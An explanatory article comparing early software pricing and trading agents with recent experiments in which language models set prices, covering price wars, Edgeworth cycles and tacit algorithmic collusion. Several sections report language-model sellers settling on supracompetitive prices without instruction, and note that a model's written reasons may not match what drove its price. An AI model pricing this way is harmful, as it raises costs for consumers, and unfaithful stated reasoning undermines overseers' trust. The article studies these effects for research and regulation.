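# Which classical agent-commerce findings reappear in language-model agent markets

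## Two generations of trading agents and how to compare them

A trading agent is a computer program that buys, sells or bargains on behalf of a person or a firm. Researchers began building such programs for the web in the mid-1990s. When many agents traded in one market, the researchers observed that prices ran in cycles, sellers raced to reprice faster than their rivals, and tournament entrants found gaps in the rules. Since 2024, other researchers have run similar experiments using large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as buyers and sellers. Some of the new results look much like the old ones, but deciding whether they are the same takes a little price theory and a rule for comparing experiments.

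### The early programs

*Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, a survey by Guttman, Moukas and Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, described software that automates parts of buying and selling over the internet. The simplest kind was the shopbot, a program that collects prices from many sellers for a buyer. *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, by Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), gave the example of a shopper who wants the first Harry Potter book. Checking three online bookshops by hand took five minutes and saved one cent. The shopbot DealPilot returned roughly fifty offers within twenty seconds, and the cheapest was half a dollar lower. A pricebot automatically sets and changes a seller's price. The bookseller Books.com already ran one that checked the prices at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and slightly undercut the lowest. Kephart and colleagues expected pricebots to spread as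 shopbots made buyers more alert to price. They simulated markets full of pricebots, and some of these markets fell into endless price wars.

Other programs negotiated prices. In Kasbah, a marketplace built by the MIT Media Laboratory, people used agents to buy or sell physical goods, and the agents haggled one on one. The Trading Agent Competition (TAC), an annual research tournament that began in 2000, set more complicated problems, with teams entering purpose-built trading programs to compete in a simulated market. *Competitive Benchmarking* (Ketter, 2013) lists the tournament's games, which covered travel, supply chains, market design, search advertising and electric power. Because firms kept their own trading software secret, researchers otherwise lacked a set of rival programs to study, and the tournament provided one that anyone could examine after the event.

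In all of this work, a programmer chose either the strategy or the rule by which the program learned one. The programs read numbers in fixed formats and rarely needed prose. Kephart and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they saw no reason to teach agents to read advertisements.

### Language models as traders

A language-model trading agent is a large language model with a goal stated in words, a memory of past events and the ability to buy, sell or bargain. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) built pricing agents of this kind in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In each round, the model receives a text containing an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the cost of the product, a record of the last 100 rounds (every seller's price, and the agent's own sales and profit) and the notes it wrote in the previous round. It then explains its reasoning, writes new notes and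 sets a price. The model receives no pricing formula and learns about demand for the product only through its own sales.

A deployment is everything around the model that shapes its decisions: the prompt, the memory, the information it sees, the answer format and how often it has to answer. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) obtained high prices from a model in one deployment and prices near cost from the same model in another.

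Most branches of the older research now have a counterpart in work on language-model agents. *Institutional AI* (2026), one of several works that make the connection explicit, traces the study of collusion among algorithms from the shopbot and pricebot papers of 1999 to sellers that run on language models. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a buyer model and a seller model haggle over real consumer products much as Kasbah's agents did. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) puts language-model agents on both sides of a simulated market for restaurant orders and home repairs. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates 30 days of trading among 100 agents in a second-hand market.

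### Cost, price and the Bertrand argument

Bichler and colleagues' simplest market illustrates all the price theory needed for the comparison. Two sellers offer identical goods to buyers who together want 1,000 units per round. If prices are in dollars, each additional unit costs a seller $0.10, which is its *marginal cost*. The most buyers will pay is $0.36 per unit, their *reservation price*. (A seller's reservation price is the least it will accept.) Because buyers take all 1,000 units at any price up to $0.36, two sellers acting as one firm would charge $0.36, the *monopoly price*, and make a combined profit of $260 per round.

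The sellers now set their prices separately, in steps of 1.3 cents. Every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, and sellers with equal prices share the demand. If both charge $0.36, each sells 500 units and earns $130. A seller that drops one step, to $0.347, sells all 1,000 units and earns $247, while its rival earns nothing. The rival then has the same reason to undercut. At $0.139 the gain from undercutting is smaller, since a seller earns $26 by cutting its price and $19.50 by sharing the market. At $0.126 the gain disappears, because each seller earns $13 and a further cut would bring 1,000 sales at a margin of 1.3 cents, which is also $13. Raising the price doesn't help either, since a seller that charges more than its rival sells nothing.

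Strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* when no participant can gain by changing only its own. The same check works for any number of sellers. If *n* sellers share the market equally and all charge *k* steps above cost, with step size δ and total demand *D*, each earns *k*δ*D*/*n*. A seller that undercuts by one step takes the whole market and earns (*k* − 1)δ*D*, so the common price is stable only if *k* ≤ *n*/(*n* − 1). A stable price is thus at most two steps above cost with two sellers, and at most one step above with three or more. As the steps get smaller, this margin shrinks towards zero.

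The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand made this argument in 1883. It implies that even two sellers are enough to bring the price down to cost. The *competitive price* is the one that sellers reach when each responds only to the present round. Here it is at or just above marginal cost, and economists call any higher price *supracompetitive*.

However, the argument depends on assumptions that each fail in some of the experiments. It assumes that buyers know every price. Economists had shown before the web that when comparing prices takes time, buyers may reasonably choose not to do it, and sellers can then charge more than cost. Shopbots interested Kephart and colleagues because they saved buyers much of that time. The argument also assumes that the goods are identical. Fish and colleagues used a market, standard in research on pricing algorithms, in which buyers see the two products as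 different, so a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. With a marginal cost of 1, the equilibrium price for a single round of that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93, so a seller who charges 47 percent above cost is competing normally.

Bertrand's model also assumes that sellers meet only once. Sellers who meet repeatedly may forgo a profitable price cut because they expect their rival to respond. The theory of repeated games shows that such expectations can sustain prices anywhere from near the competitive level to near the monopoly level. The theory establishes which outcomes are possible but, as Bichler and colleagues point out, does not predict which one a given pair of sellers will reach, so that has to be determined by experiment.

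### When an old finding counts as recurrent

An old finding fully recurs if the same outcome appears from the same cause under reasonably similar conditions. The cause is much harder to check than the outcome, which is the easiest of the three provided that each market's prices are compared with its own competitive and monopoly prices.

The two sellers above could produce two very different histories of 21 rounds in which buyers pay the same average price, $0.23. In the first, both sellers charge $0.23 throughout, because each expects its rival to match any cut. In the second, they undercut each other one step at a time, so that the lowest price falls from $0.36 in the first round to $0.10 in the last, and then one seller returns to $0.36. A study that reported only averages would not distinguish the price war from the market where neither seller undercuts the other. Bichler and colleagues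 warn of this problem and want regulators to look at prices round by round.

Before language models, researchers studying pricing programs already had to ask whether sellers using Q-learning were colluding. In Q-learning, a program learns by trial and error how much profit each price will eventually bring, and in simulations these sellers often settle on high prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, under which collusion requires a scheme that rewards a firm for keeping its price up and punishes it for cutting. Yet Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) report in *Algorithmic collusion* that learning programs sometimes arrive at high prices in markets designed to make collusion impossible.

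*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives two kinds of explanation: some programs learn to retaliate, and others make statistical mistakes. Such a mistake can arise when a seller learns only from the price it charged. Suppose it tries a low price in a round when its rival's price is also low. It earns little, records low prices as unprofitable and stops trying them. In one stylised experiment that the book describes, prices ended at competitive levels when sellers also learned what every other price would have earned, and above those levels when they did not. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) goes further, with a model in which sellers consider only present profit and have no means of colluding. Prices still climb to collusive levels from time to time before price-cutting brings them down.

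So a high price alone is poor evidence of why the price is high. Experimenters can get better evidence by intervening in the market. They can force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other punishes it, or change how much weight the programs give to future profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that Calvano and colleagues relied on both tests when they classed one set of Q-learning results as genuine collusion. Language models allow another test, which Fish and colleagues ran by rewinding their simulations, replacing an agent's notes with different ones and comparing the prices that followed. Reading the notes alone would prove less, because a model's stated reasons may not match what produced the price.

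Conditions are the last check, and three pricing studies show how far they can drift apart.

| | Kephart and colleagues, main pricebot simulations | Fish and colleagues, main experiment | Bichler and colleagues, identical goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers | 5 | 2 | 2 in most markets, 3 or 4 in some |
| How buyers choose | 25% check one price, 25% check two, 50% check all | All see both prices but also weigh differences between the products | All buy from the cheapest seller |
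| What sellers see | Ranges from own profit only to all prices and buyers' search habits | All prices, own sales and own profit | Own results, with rivals' prices visible or hidden |
| Length of play with language models | None took part | 300 rounds | 300 or 2,000 rounds |

The comparison also depends on how long the agents play. Bichler and colleagues ran conventional learning programs against one another. Pairs that could calculate what every price would have earned settled on prices near cost within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of about 600,000. A conventional program's high price in round 300 may therefore be temporary, and 300 rounds are too few to show whether a language model's high price would last any longer.

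If the outcome matches an old finding but the cause differs, the resemblance is only superficial, and the old remedy may not work. If the conditions are very different, even a clear match or mismatch doesn't settle whether the old finding has reappeared.

### What the evidence can bear

Almost all of the evidence from both generations comes from simulation. Kephart and colleagues modeled buyers who followed fixed rules, and TAC's markets were artificial. Bansal and colleagues used synthetic customers and businesses. BazaarBench takes its goods and starting prices from a sample of eBay listings, but a language model wrote the traders' personas. Fish and colleagues name Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand platform Xianyu as recent adopters of generative-AI pricing tools, but the simulations provide only suggestive evidence of how those tools behave against live competitors.

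Many of the laboratory markets are also small. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that economic experiments with language models rely on heavily restricted set-ups, often with two agents and a fixed protocol. *Market-Bench* (2026) has 20 agents but only one market configuration and six time steps, too few to complete the 21-round price war described above.

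Models also change quickly. Fish and colleagues collected their main data from GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. They later repeated the work with GPT-5.2 and again found supracompetitive prices. That is reassuring for their finding, but few others have been rechecked on a newer model. Many of the new papers are preprints that have not been peer reviewed. Language models also answer partly at random, so the same experiment can turn out differently when repeated. Fish and colleagues ran each of their two main prompts 21 times, but Bichler and colleagues ran each of their markets with differently deployed agents only once, for 300 rounds. They present these runs as illustrations of what can happen, not as estimates of what usually happens.

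## Price wars and high prices among early pricing programs

Kephart and colleagues at IBM found endless price wars in a market small enough to work through by hand. Five sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. The buyers' reservation prices are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so at a price *p* a fraction 1 − *p* of them will buy. A quarter of the buyers check one seller at random, a quarter check two, and half check all five, as a shopbot would. Each buyer goes to the cheapest seller it has checked.

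Profit per buyer is *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 at the monopoly price of 0.5. If all five sellers charged that price, each would serve a fifth of the market and earn 0.05, the most possible in a cartel that splits profit equally.

### Three pricing rules and an endless war

The researchers tried three pricing rules, which differ mainly in how much information they need. The *derivative follower* uses only its own profit. It moves its price in small steps in one direction until profit falls, then reverses. The *myoptimal* ("myopically optimal") rule uses the rivals' current prices and the buyers' search habits to pick the price that will earn the most until another seller changes its own. Economists call this a best response. The *game-theoretic* rule uses the buyers' search habits but not the rivals' current prices, and draws a price at random from a distribution calculated in advance.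 Sellers repriced one at a time, at random intervals.

Best-responders cause the price war. The cheapest seller attracts 65 percent of all buyers: 5 percent from the group that checks one price, 10 percent from the group that checks two, and the whole 50 percent that checks every price. The most expensive seller gets only the 5 percent who check its price alone. If all five sellers start at 0.5, one of them can raise its profit from 0.05 to about 0.16 by cutting its price slightly. The next seller to reprice then undercuts that one, and prices fall.

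Eventually the margin becomes so thin that a seller earns more by no longer competing for the bargain hunters. At a price of 0.5, it would have the highest price in the market and earn 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Undercutting earns 0.65*p*(1 − *p*), which falls to the same amount at *p* ≈ 0.0196, and the seller then jumps back to 0.5. (The paper's text gives the undercutter 80 percent of the market, but 65 percent reproduces the paper's threshold.)

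*Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) describes what happens next in an earlier version of the model. The other sellers also return to high prices, one after another, until only one seller still charges a low price. That seller can then raise its price almost to the level of the others and still be the cheapest. Once it does, the undercutting begins again. Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle.

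In Bertrand's model, a price war ends with prices at or just above cost. The IBM market has no stable set of prices, because a seller that is undercut can raise its price and still sell to buyers who check only one seller. Greenwald and Kephart prove that this instability holds when buyers check either one seller or all of them. Two sellers cannot stay at the same lowest price, since either would gain by cutting its price slightly. A seller that is not the cheapest serves only the buyers who don't compare, so it should charge them the monopoly price. That leaves one cheap seller and four expensive ones, and the cheap seller would then gain by raising its price to just below theirs.

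There is still an equilibrium in random prices, and the game-theoretic rule follows it. Let *F* be the probability that a given rival charges less than *p*. Every price in use must earn the same on average, because otherwise a seller would favour the better ones. For this market the condition works out as

*p*(1 − *p*) × [0.05 + 0.10(1 − *F*) + 0.50(1 − *F*)⁴] = 0.0125.

The three terms in brackets represent the buyers who check one, two and five prices. A seller wins a buyer who checks five prices only if all four rivals charge more, which is why the last term has a fourth power. In the solution, half of all prices are below about 0.11. These sellers compete harder than the best-responders because they must set prices without seeing what the others charge and the reward for being cheapest is so large.

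### Why the least informed sellers earned the most

Kephart and colleagues measured average profits in markets where all five sellers followed the same rule and in markets where one seller followed a different rule from the other four. Each cell below gives the lone seller's profit, followed by the average for the other four.

| Lone seller | Against four game-theoretic | Against four best-responders | Against four derivative followers |
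|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.0129 / 0.0129 | 0.0119 / 0.0169 | 0.0536 / 0.0226 |
| Best-responder | 0.0185 / 0.0109 | 0.0337 / 0.0337 | 0.0690 / 0.0225 |
| Derivative follower | 0.0134 / 0.0159 | 0.0136 / 0.0361 | 0.0387 / 0.0387 |

In markets with a single type of seller, the derivative followers earned the most, at 0.0387 each, or 77 percent of what a cartel would have made, although they had the least information of the three types. Greenwald and Kephart explain how their prices drift upwards. Suppose seller A charges more than seller B and lowers its price, but not by enough to undercut B. A wins no customers and makes less on each sale, so it starts raising its price. B soon finds that it can charge more too. Prices tend to rise because a downward run needs well-timed steps from both sellers and breaks easily, while an upward run continues with little difficulty.

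Greenwald and Kephart called the result tacit collusion. It would not meet Harrington's definition, because a derivative follower ignores its rivals and so cannot punish them. Recent research has found other simple routines with the same effect. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) describes one in which firms try random prices, estimate demand as though they had no competitors, and then charge the best price according to that estimate. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that firms' prices come to move together under such a routine even when each firm experiments independently. When a seller's price increases tend to coincide with its rivals', it loses few customers, so its data make buyers look more tolerant of high prices than they are.

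The derivative followers would not keep their high profits if sellers could choose their own pricing rules. A seller that switched to best response would raise its profit from 0.0387 to 0.0690 by undercutting the other four just enough to take most of the market, and the others' profits would fall to 0.0225. Kephart and colleagues expected each remaining seller to switch as well, until all five were best-responders earning 0.0337. None would then gain by switching back, since a lone derivative follower among best-responders earns only 0.0136. They compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each participant gains by defecting but all end up worse off when everyone defects.

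The best-response rule requires detailed knowledge of how buyers search, which Kephart and colleagues thought firms would rarely have. A firm without it might have to settle for derivative following. Knowing less also made competition calmer in a different IBM market, where three brokers chose both a price and which of three categories of news to sell. Brokers that compared all 4,008 combinations of price and categories fell into repeated wars over the same few niches, and readers with less popular interests sometimes had no broker serving them. Brokers that considered only a handful of options, mostly close to their current choice, settled into separate niches for long periods before one of them noticed a chance to invade another's.

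### Programs that look ahead

Kephart and colleagues at IBM found that a seller could beat the best-response rule by repricing faster than everyone else or by looking further ahead. A best-responder cuts its price without considering how rivals will react. The group used Q-learning to give a seller that foresight.

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry for every price it could charge in every situation it could face. Each entry estimates the profit that the price will bring now and later, with later profit counting for less. After each move the program corrects one entry:

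new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit now + δ × best entry in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate, and the discount factor δ sets how much weight future profit gets. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, if an entry stands at 5.00, the price has just earned 0.30, and the best entry in the new situation is 5.20, the entry becomes 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. If a low price provokes a costly reaction, its entry will gradually fall, even if the price earns well at first. The program must also try prices that look inferior, since it learns nothing about a price it never charges.

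The IBM version had two sellers, the situation was the rival's current price, and δ was 0.5. Against a best-responder, the Q-learning seller undercut slightly while prices were high, as a best-responder would. Once the rival's price fell below 0.196, it dropped straight to 0.037, the floor of the price war in a two-seller market. This sacrificed profit at first, since a price of 0.037 earns about 0.03 per buyer and a small cut from 0.196 would have earned almost 0.14. But the rival could no longer gain by undercutting, so it jumped to 0.5, and the Q-learning seller then undercut that price and earned about 0.22. Skipping the least profitable stretch of the war raised the Q-learning seller's average profit to 0.1089 and its rival's to 0.1076, compared with 0.0892 each for two best-responders.

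When both sellers used Q-learning, prices never fell below 0.44, and the sellers earned 0.1254 and 0.1171, together 97 percent of a cartel's profit. They still had price wars, but one seller ended each war almost immediately with a sharp cut that led the other to return its price to 0.5. The cut resembles a punishment, but it is part of the normal cycle and happens even when neither seller has broken a pattern of high prices.

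Neither program fully settled on this arrangement. Q-learning reliably finds the best policy against an opponent whose behavior is fixed, but when both sellers learn, each keeps changing the conditions the other is learning from. Kephart and Tesauro (2000) describe a lopsided outcome in *Pseudo-Convergent Q-Learning by Competitive Pricebots*, in which small errors in the estimates never disappear, and say that ordinary single-agent Q-learning has no equivalent. The method was also hard to extend to more sellers because its table needs a separate entry for every combination of their prices, and Kephart and colleagues judged it unworkable for three or more.

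### High prices without a price war

Pricing software was common by the time economists returned to the subject. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of over 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015, in which more than a third of sellers had automated their prices. The paper tests whether Q-learning programs learn to collude without being instructed to. Earlier experiments had left this open. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning firms choosing how much to produce held back output, which raises prices. However, programs with no memory or foresight held back even more, and a program without memory cannot punish a rival for its past actions.

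Calvano and colleagues used the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues later adopted, with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.93. In each round, both programs chose at the same time from 15 prices, taking into account the two prices from the previous round. Each program's table therefore covered 225 situations and had 3,375 entries. The programs chose entirely at random at first, then experimented less and less. In the version the researchers studied most closely, about 14 percent of prices were still random after 500,000 rounds. A run ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds.

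They measured the result by the profit gain, (π − π<sub>N</sub>)/(π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>), where π is average profit, π<sub>N</sub> is profit at competitive prices and π<sub>M</sub> is profit at monopoly prices. It is 0 under normal competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the profit gain was between 70 and 90 percent. In the version they studied most closely, it averaged 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. About 64 percent of the two-seller runs ended in constant prices. The others cycled, mostly between two pairs of prices, unlike the long slide of the IBM price war.

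The threat of punishment helps explain why neither program cut its price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) gives a simple example with a monopoly price of 4 and a competitive price of 1. A program charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 or both charged 1 in the last round, and otherwise charges 1. If its rival undercuts, it therefore drops to 1 and returns to 4 only after both have charged 1 in the same round. A seller considering a cut would have to weigh higher profit in one round against lower profit in the next.

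Calvano and colleagues tested for something similar by forcing one trained program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced that program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in over 95 percent of cases. When the forced cut was small, both programs then charged even less than the cut price. The researchers argued that this overshoot was a sign of punishment, because a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not overshoot.

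They also made the programs more short-sighted. As the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from over 80 percent to 16 percent. A theory of punishment predicts this drop, because a future penalty cannot deter a seller that hardly values the future. But the test does not isolate the effect of short-sightedness, because changing the discount factor also changes how quickly new experience replaces old in the table. The profit gain also rose slightly when the factor fell further.

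### Does punishment hold the prices up?

The forced price cut became the main evidence that programs could learn to collude. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* repeated the experiment in 2026 with 1,024 pairs of programs and confirmed the basic pattern. The rival also cut its price in almost every pair, and the forced one-round cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

The study then switched off learning and tried other interventions. When one program had to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other still cut its own in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, as Epivent and Lambin had found earlier. A rule that punishes any price change is possible in theory, but it would be an odd way to protect a cartel. In 914 pairs, play ended in the same place from all 225 starting situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. This weakens the argument from price recovery, and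 the response to a price rise also weakens the argument from overshooting.

In a harder test, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* calculated the most profitable sequence of prices a seller could use against each trained partner and found that deviating this way would raise discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues had put the average loss from imperfect play at only 0.2 percent along the path that the programs actually followed. The paper attributes the difference to their measure, which it interprets as letting a program improve one move and then return to its old strategy, whereas the most profitable plans keep deviating. Part of the 17.5 percent also reflects shorter training, since the gain was 10.4 percent in pairs that trained until their strategies settled, though there were only five such pairs.

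This evidence suggests that the programs deter the crude price cut in Calvano and colleagues' test but not more profitable deviations. According to the new study, neither program discovers these deviations because experimentation fades and neither tries them. As the programs settle, they visit fewer and fewer situations, so most values in the table are either unchanged from the start or based on a handful of trials. The resulting high prices have more in common with those of derivative followers than the original interpretation suggested, although Q-learning programs, unlike derivative followers, react to their rivals.

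### How much depends on the settings

If high prices come partly from what the programs never try, the amount of experimentation and the list of available prices should affect them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which high prices persist among Q-learning sellers that experiment only a limited amount, and a minimum probability that such prices emerge. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* varied the number of available prices but not the length of training. Sellers ended 64 percent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price with 15 prices, but only 23 percent with 200. Calvano and colleagues had found a much smaller effect, with a profit gain of 70 percent for 100 prices, but they measured profit instead of price and let each run continue until the strategies settled.

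The range of prices matters as well as their number. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gave Q-learning sellers a list of prices that extended far enough below the competitive price to allow a severe price war. Every program learned to start such a war in response to some cheating, typically 28 percent of the time, and the sellers earned 1.39 times the competitive profit. With the range that Calvano and colleagues used, which stops just below the competitive price, the programs only matched a rival's cut and earned 1.22 times the competitive profit. With the wider range but only 100,000 or 300,000 rounds of training, just one program in 50 learned to start a war, and it seldom did so. Some Q-learning programs can therefore learn a real punishment if the list includes low enough prices and training lasts long enough.

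Whether high prices hold steady depends on when sellers set them. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) contrasts Calvano and colleagues' programs, which move simultaneously and settle on fixed prices, with those of the economist Timo Klein, whose 2021 experiments had sellers take turns. Klein's programs learned Edgeworth cycles, which *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) describes as asymmetric cycles in which customers pass back and forth between the sellers. The IBM sellers also repriced at different times, so Klein's experiment resembles the IBM model more closely. The absence of a price war in Calvano and colleagues' market therefore doesn't show that better learning eliminates price wars.

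These experiments do not show who would choose such settings. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, treated the choice as a game between the programs' designers. Each designer picked one of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, discount factor and fixed experimentation rate, and the researchers simulated each of the one million pairings 40 times. Kephart and colleagues had posed the same problem in a profit table for three pricing rules. In both cases, the most profitable arrangements broke down once each side pursued its own profit. Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which the programs choose a random price about 28 percent of the time and use a discount factor of 0.22. Prices in this equilibrium are noisy and slightly above the competitive level. They concluded that steady high prices, or clean Edgeworth cycles,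 may be evidence that the designers themselves have coordinated.

That conclusion depends on how they scored the programs. Each program's payoff was its average profit over 40,000 rounds of learning, so a long period of random pricing lowered its payoff. In the market that Calvano and colleagues studied, learning took an average of 850,000 rounds at mid-range settings, or about eight years with a new price every five minutes. A firm would more plausibly train its program in a simulation first, where mistakes lose no money. But the program would then face a competitor it had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent. It recovered most of the way as the programs adapted to each other, but this took tens of thousands more rounds, which at the same pace would mean months of low profits in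 a live market.

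## Prices when language models set them

A language model can set prices without the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds that Q-learning programs needed. In experiments by Fish and colleagues, pairs of models reached high prices within 300 rounds. In other experiments, language models have priced near cost, repeatedly lowered and raised prices in a pattern much like the IBM price cycle, or undercut one another until most sellers went bankrupt. The choice of model explains only part of this variation, since Google's Gemini 3 Flash appears at both extremes.

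### Two prompts for the same job

Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 one of two prompts that differed by a few lines. Both instructed the model to put the user's long-run profit first and to explore many pricing strategies. The first also ruled out "actions which undermine profitability". The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and noted that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars, and neither disclosed that the rival was also a program.

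Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47 over the last 50 rounds. The second prompt led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive level and the monopoly price of 1.93. The first prompt led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to combined profits close to the highest possible. Agents with the first prompt consistently agreed, when asked, that cheaper products sell more, so the second prompt's remark to that effect may have mattered only because it drew attention to price cuts as an option.

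When an agent with the first prompt competed against one with the second, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the second prompt charged less than its rival and earned more, as did a lone best-responder among derivative followers in the IBM simulations.

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs lost most of their extra profit when future profit counted for less. Fish and colleagues also tried to make their agents less patient, using a version of the second prompt that told them to prefer earlier profit to later profit. Over 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost the same as before, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. This is a weaker test than the original because the instruction gives no discount rate, so an agent could follow it and still value future profit almost as much as present profit.

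GPT-5.2, tested two years later with only the first prompt, charged 1.79 on average, with a median of 1.72. Its average profit was 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, well below GPT-4's with the same prompt.

### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the plans each agent wrote for its next round. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war. By an automatic measure, 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60 percent of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt.

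To test whether such sentences affect prices, the researchers rewound their simulations to rounds 2 through 13. They replaced an agent's plans with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it set the price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered prices by 0.038 across 4,032 trials. Both sets of trials erased the other notes, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

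The worry about price wars therefore influences prices, but each shift is only about 4 percent of the monopoly markup. Prices under the second prompt were 0.22 above the competitive level, more than five times the effect of the inserted sentence. The trials also covered only the opening rounds, before the agents had much experience of each other.

To test whether a fear of retaliation was justified, Fish and colleagues related each price to both sellers' prices in the previous round. A cut of 0.10 by the rival was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the next round under the first prompt and about 0.002 under the second. They describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. However, a seller that isn't trying to punish its rival also lowers its price when the rival does, because a lower price has become more profitable. The demand formula for this market implies that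 such a seller would answer a cut of 0.10 with one of about 0.04, which is larger than the agents' response under either prompt.

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) found a related problem with the forced price cut used to test Q-learning programs. In most of its visible-price conditions, a third to a half of the apparent punishment was what a seller maximising its present profit would have done anyway. The language-model agents may therefore be avoiding a price war that their rivals would not have started.

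This experiment provides little evidence about whether the old IBM price cycle returns, because the two products are not identical and the market has a stable competitive price. The IBM cycle arose because the cheapest seller gained a large block of customers at once, which also happens when goods are identical.

### One model, high prices and low ones

Bichler and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash in their market for identical goods, where each unit costs a seller $0.10 and buyers pay up to $0.36. They built two main kinds of agent. The *raw-history agent* follows Fish and colleagues' design. It receives both sellers' prices for each of the last 100 rounds and sets one price per round. The *summary agent* receives a table with one row for each price it has recently charged, showing average sales, average profit and the recent trend, but it does not see its rival's prices. It returns a probability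 for each of 21 prices, and the software uses those probabilities to draw its prices for the next 25 or 50 rounds, which saves money because the model is called less often.

The surplus is the $0.26 per unit between the sellers' cost and the most that buyers would pay. When two raw-history agents set prices, consumers got 15 percent of it, which corresponds to an average price of about $0.32. Two summary agents started with high prices but soon lowered them close to cost, after which consumers got 95 percent of the surplus and paid about $0.113. The first result comes from five runs of 300 rounds and the second from ten runs of 2,000 rounds.

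The two designs differ in several ways, so the researchers changed the features separately in a market with differentiated products. They scaled prices so that 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level, and ran each version five times.

| Change to the raw-history agent | Effect on prices |
|---|---|
| Choose from 21 fixed prices | Stayed near the monopoly level |
| Give probabilities instead of one price | Stayed near the monopoly level |
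| See a shorter raw history | No reduction |
| Lose sight of the rival's price | Fell by roughly half |
| See a summary instead of the raw history | Fell by roughly half |
| See a summary without the rival's price | Fell further |
| Full summary design, updated every 50 rounds | Fell to 0.13 |

The information given to the model evidently matters more than the form of its answer. The effect sizes are approximate because individual runs varied widely when the researchers changed the information.

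The agents' notes changed in the same way. When agents saw raw histories and the rival's prices, they discussed the rival in 96 to 99 percent of their notes, whether they gave one price or a set of probabilities. When they saw summaries without the rival's prices, they discussed the rival in only 3 to 6 percent of their notes and wrote instead about which of their own prices had led to sales.

Bichler and colleagues imitated the summary agent with a short formula that contains no language model. The formula mostly repeats the previous probabilities, gives more weight to prices that have recently earned a profit, and tries only a few prices above the current one. That reluctance to try higher prices produces the downward drift. The IBM derivative follower also used only its own profit, yet its prices drifted up. It searched higher and lower prices in the same way, and a high-priced seller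 in the IBM market always kept a few customers. Prices set without knowledge of rivals can therefore drift either way, depending on how a seller searches and what happens to it when it is too expensive.

### Language models against ordinary programs

Over 2,000 rounds, the summary agent, which uses a language model, took 71 to 72 percent of combined profit against each of four conventional learning programs, with ten runs per opponent. It earned this share mainly by undercutting. In the last tenth of the rounds, it charged less than its opponent 57 to 60 percent of the time, and consumers kept 72 to 84 percent of the surplus.

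The programs lost because they had not settled within 2,000 rounds and were still experimenting with high prices. The summary agent's advantage might disappear in a longer contest. One of the four programs, UCB, favors prices that have done well or that it has seldom tried. When it played against a copy of itself, prices stayed near the ceiling even after ten million rounds, so high prices for identical goods are not unique to language models.

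Bichler and colleagues also tested the raw-history agent against simple fixed rules. One rule raised its price by a step after a sale and lowered it by a step after no sale. From the third round on, the agent charged the same price as the rule. Equal prices split the customers, so the rule made a sale at every tie and raised its price another step. Both sellers reached the $0.36 ceiling in round 21 and stayed there.

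Another rule always undercut its rival's last price. The raw-history agent adapted to this pattern and took most of the profit. A seller that knows the rule will price one step below the seller's own last price can go two steps below it and win every customer. The seller can also raise its price first, and the rule will follow it up. IBM's Q-learning seller had exploited a best-responder in a similar way, by making it return to a high price.

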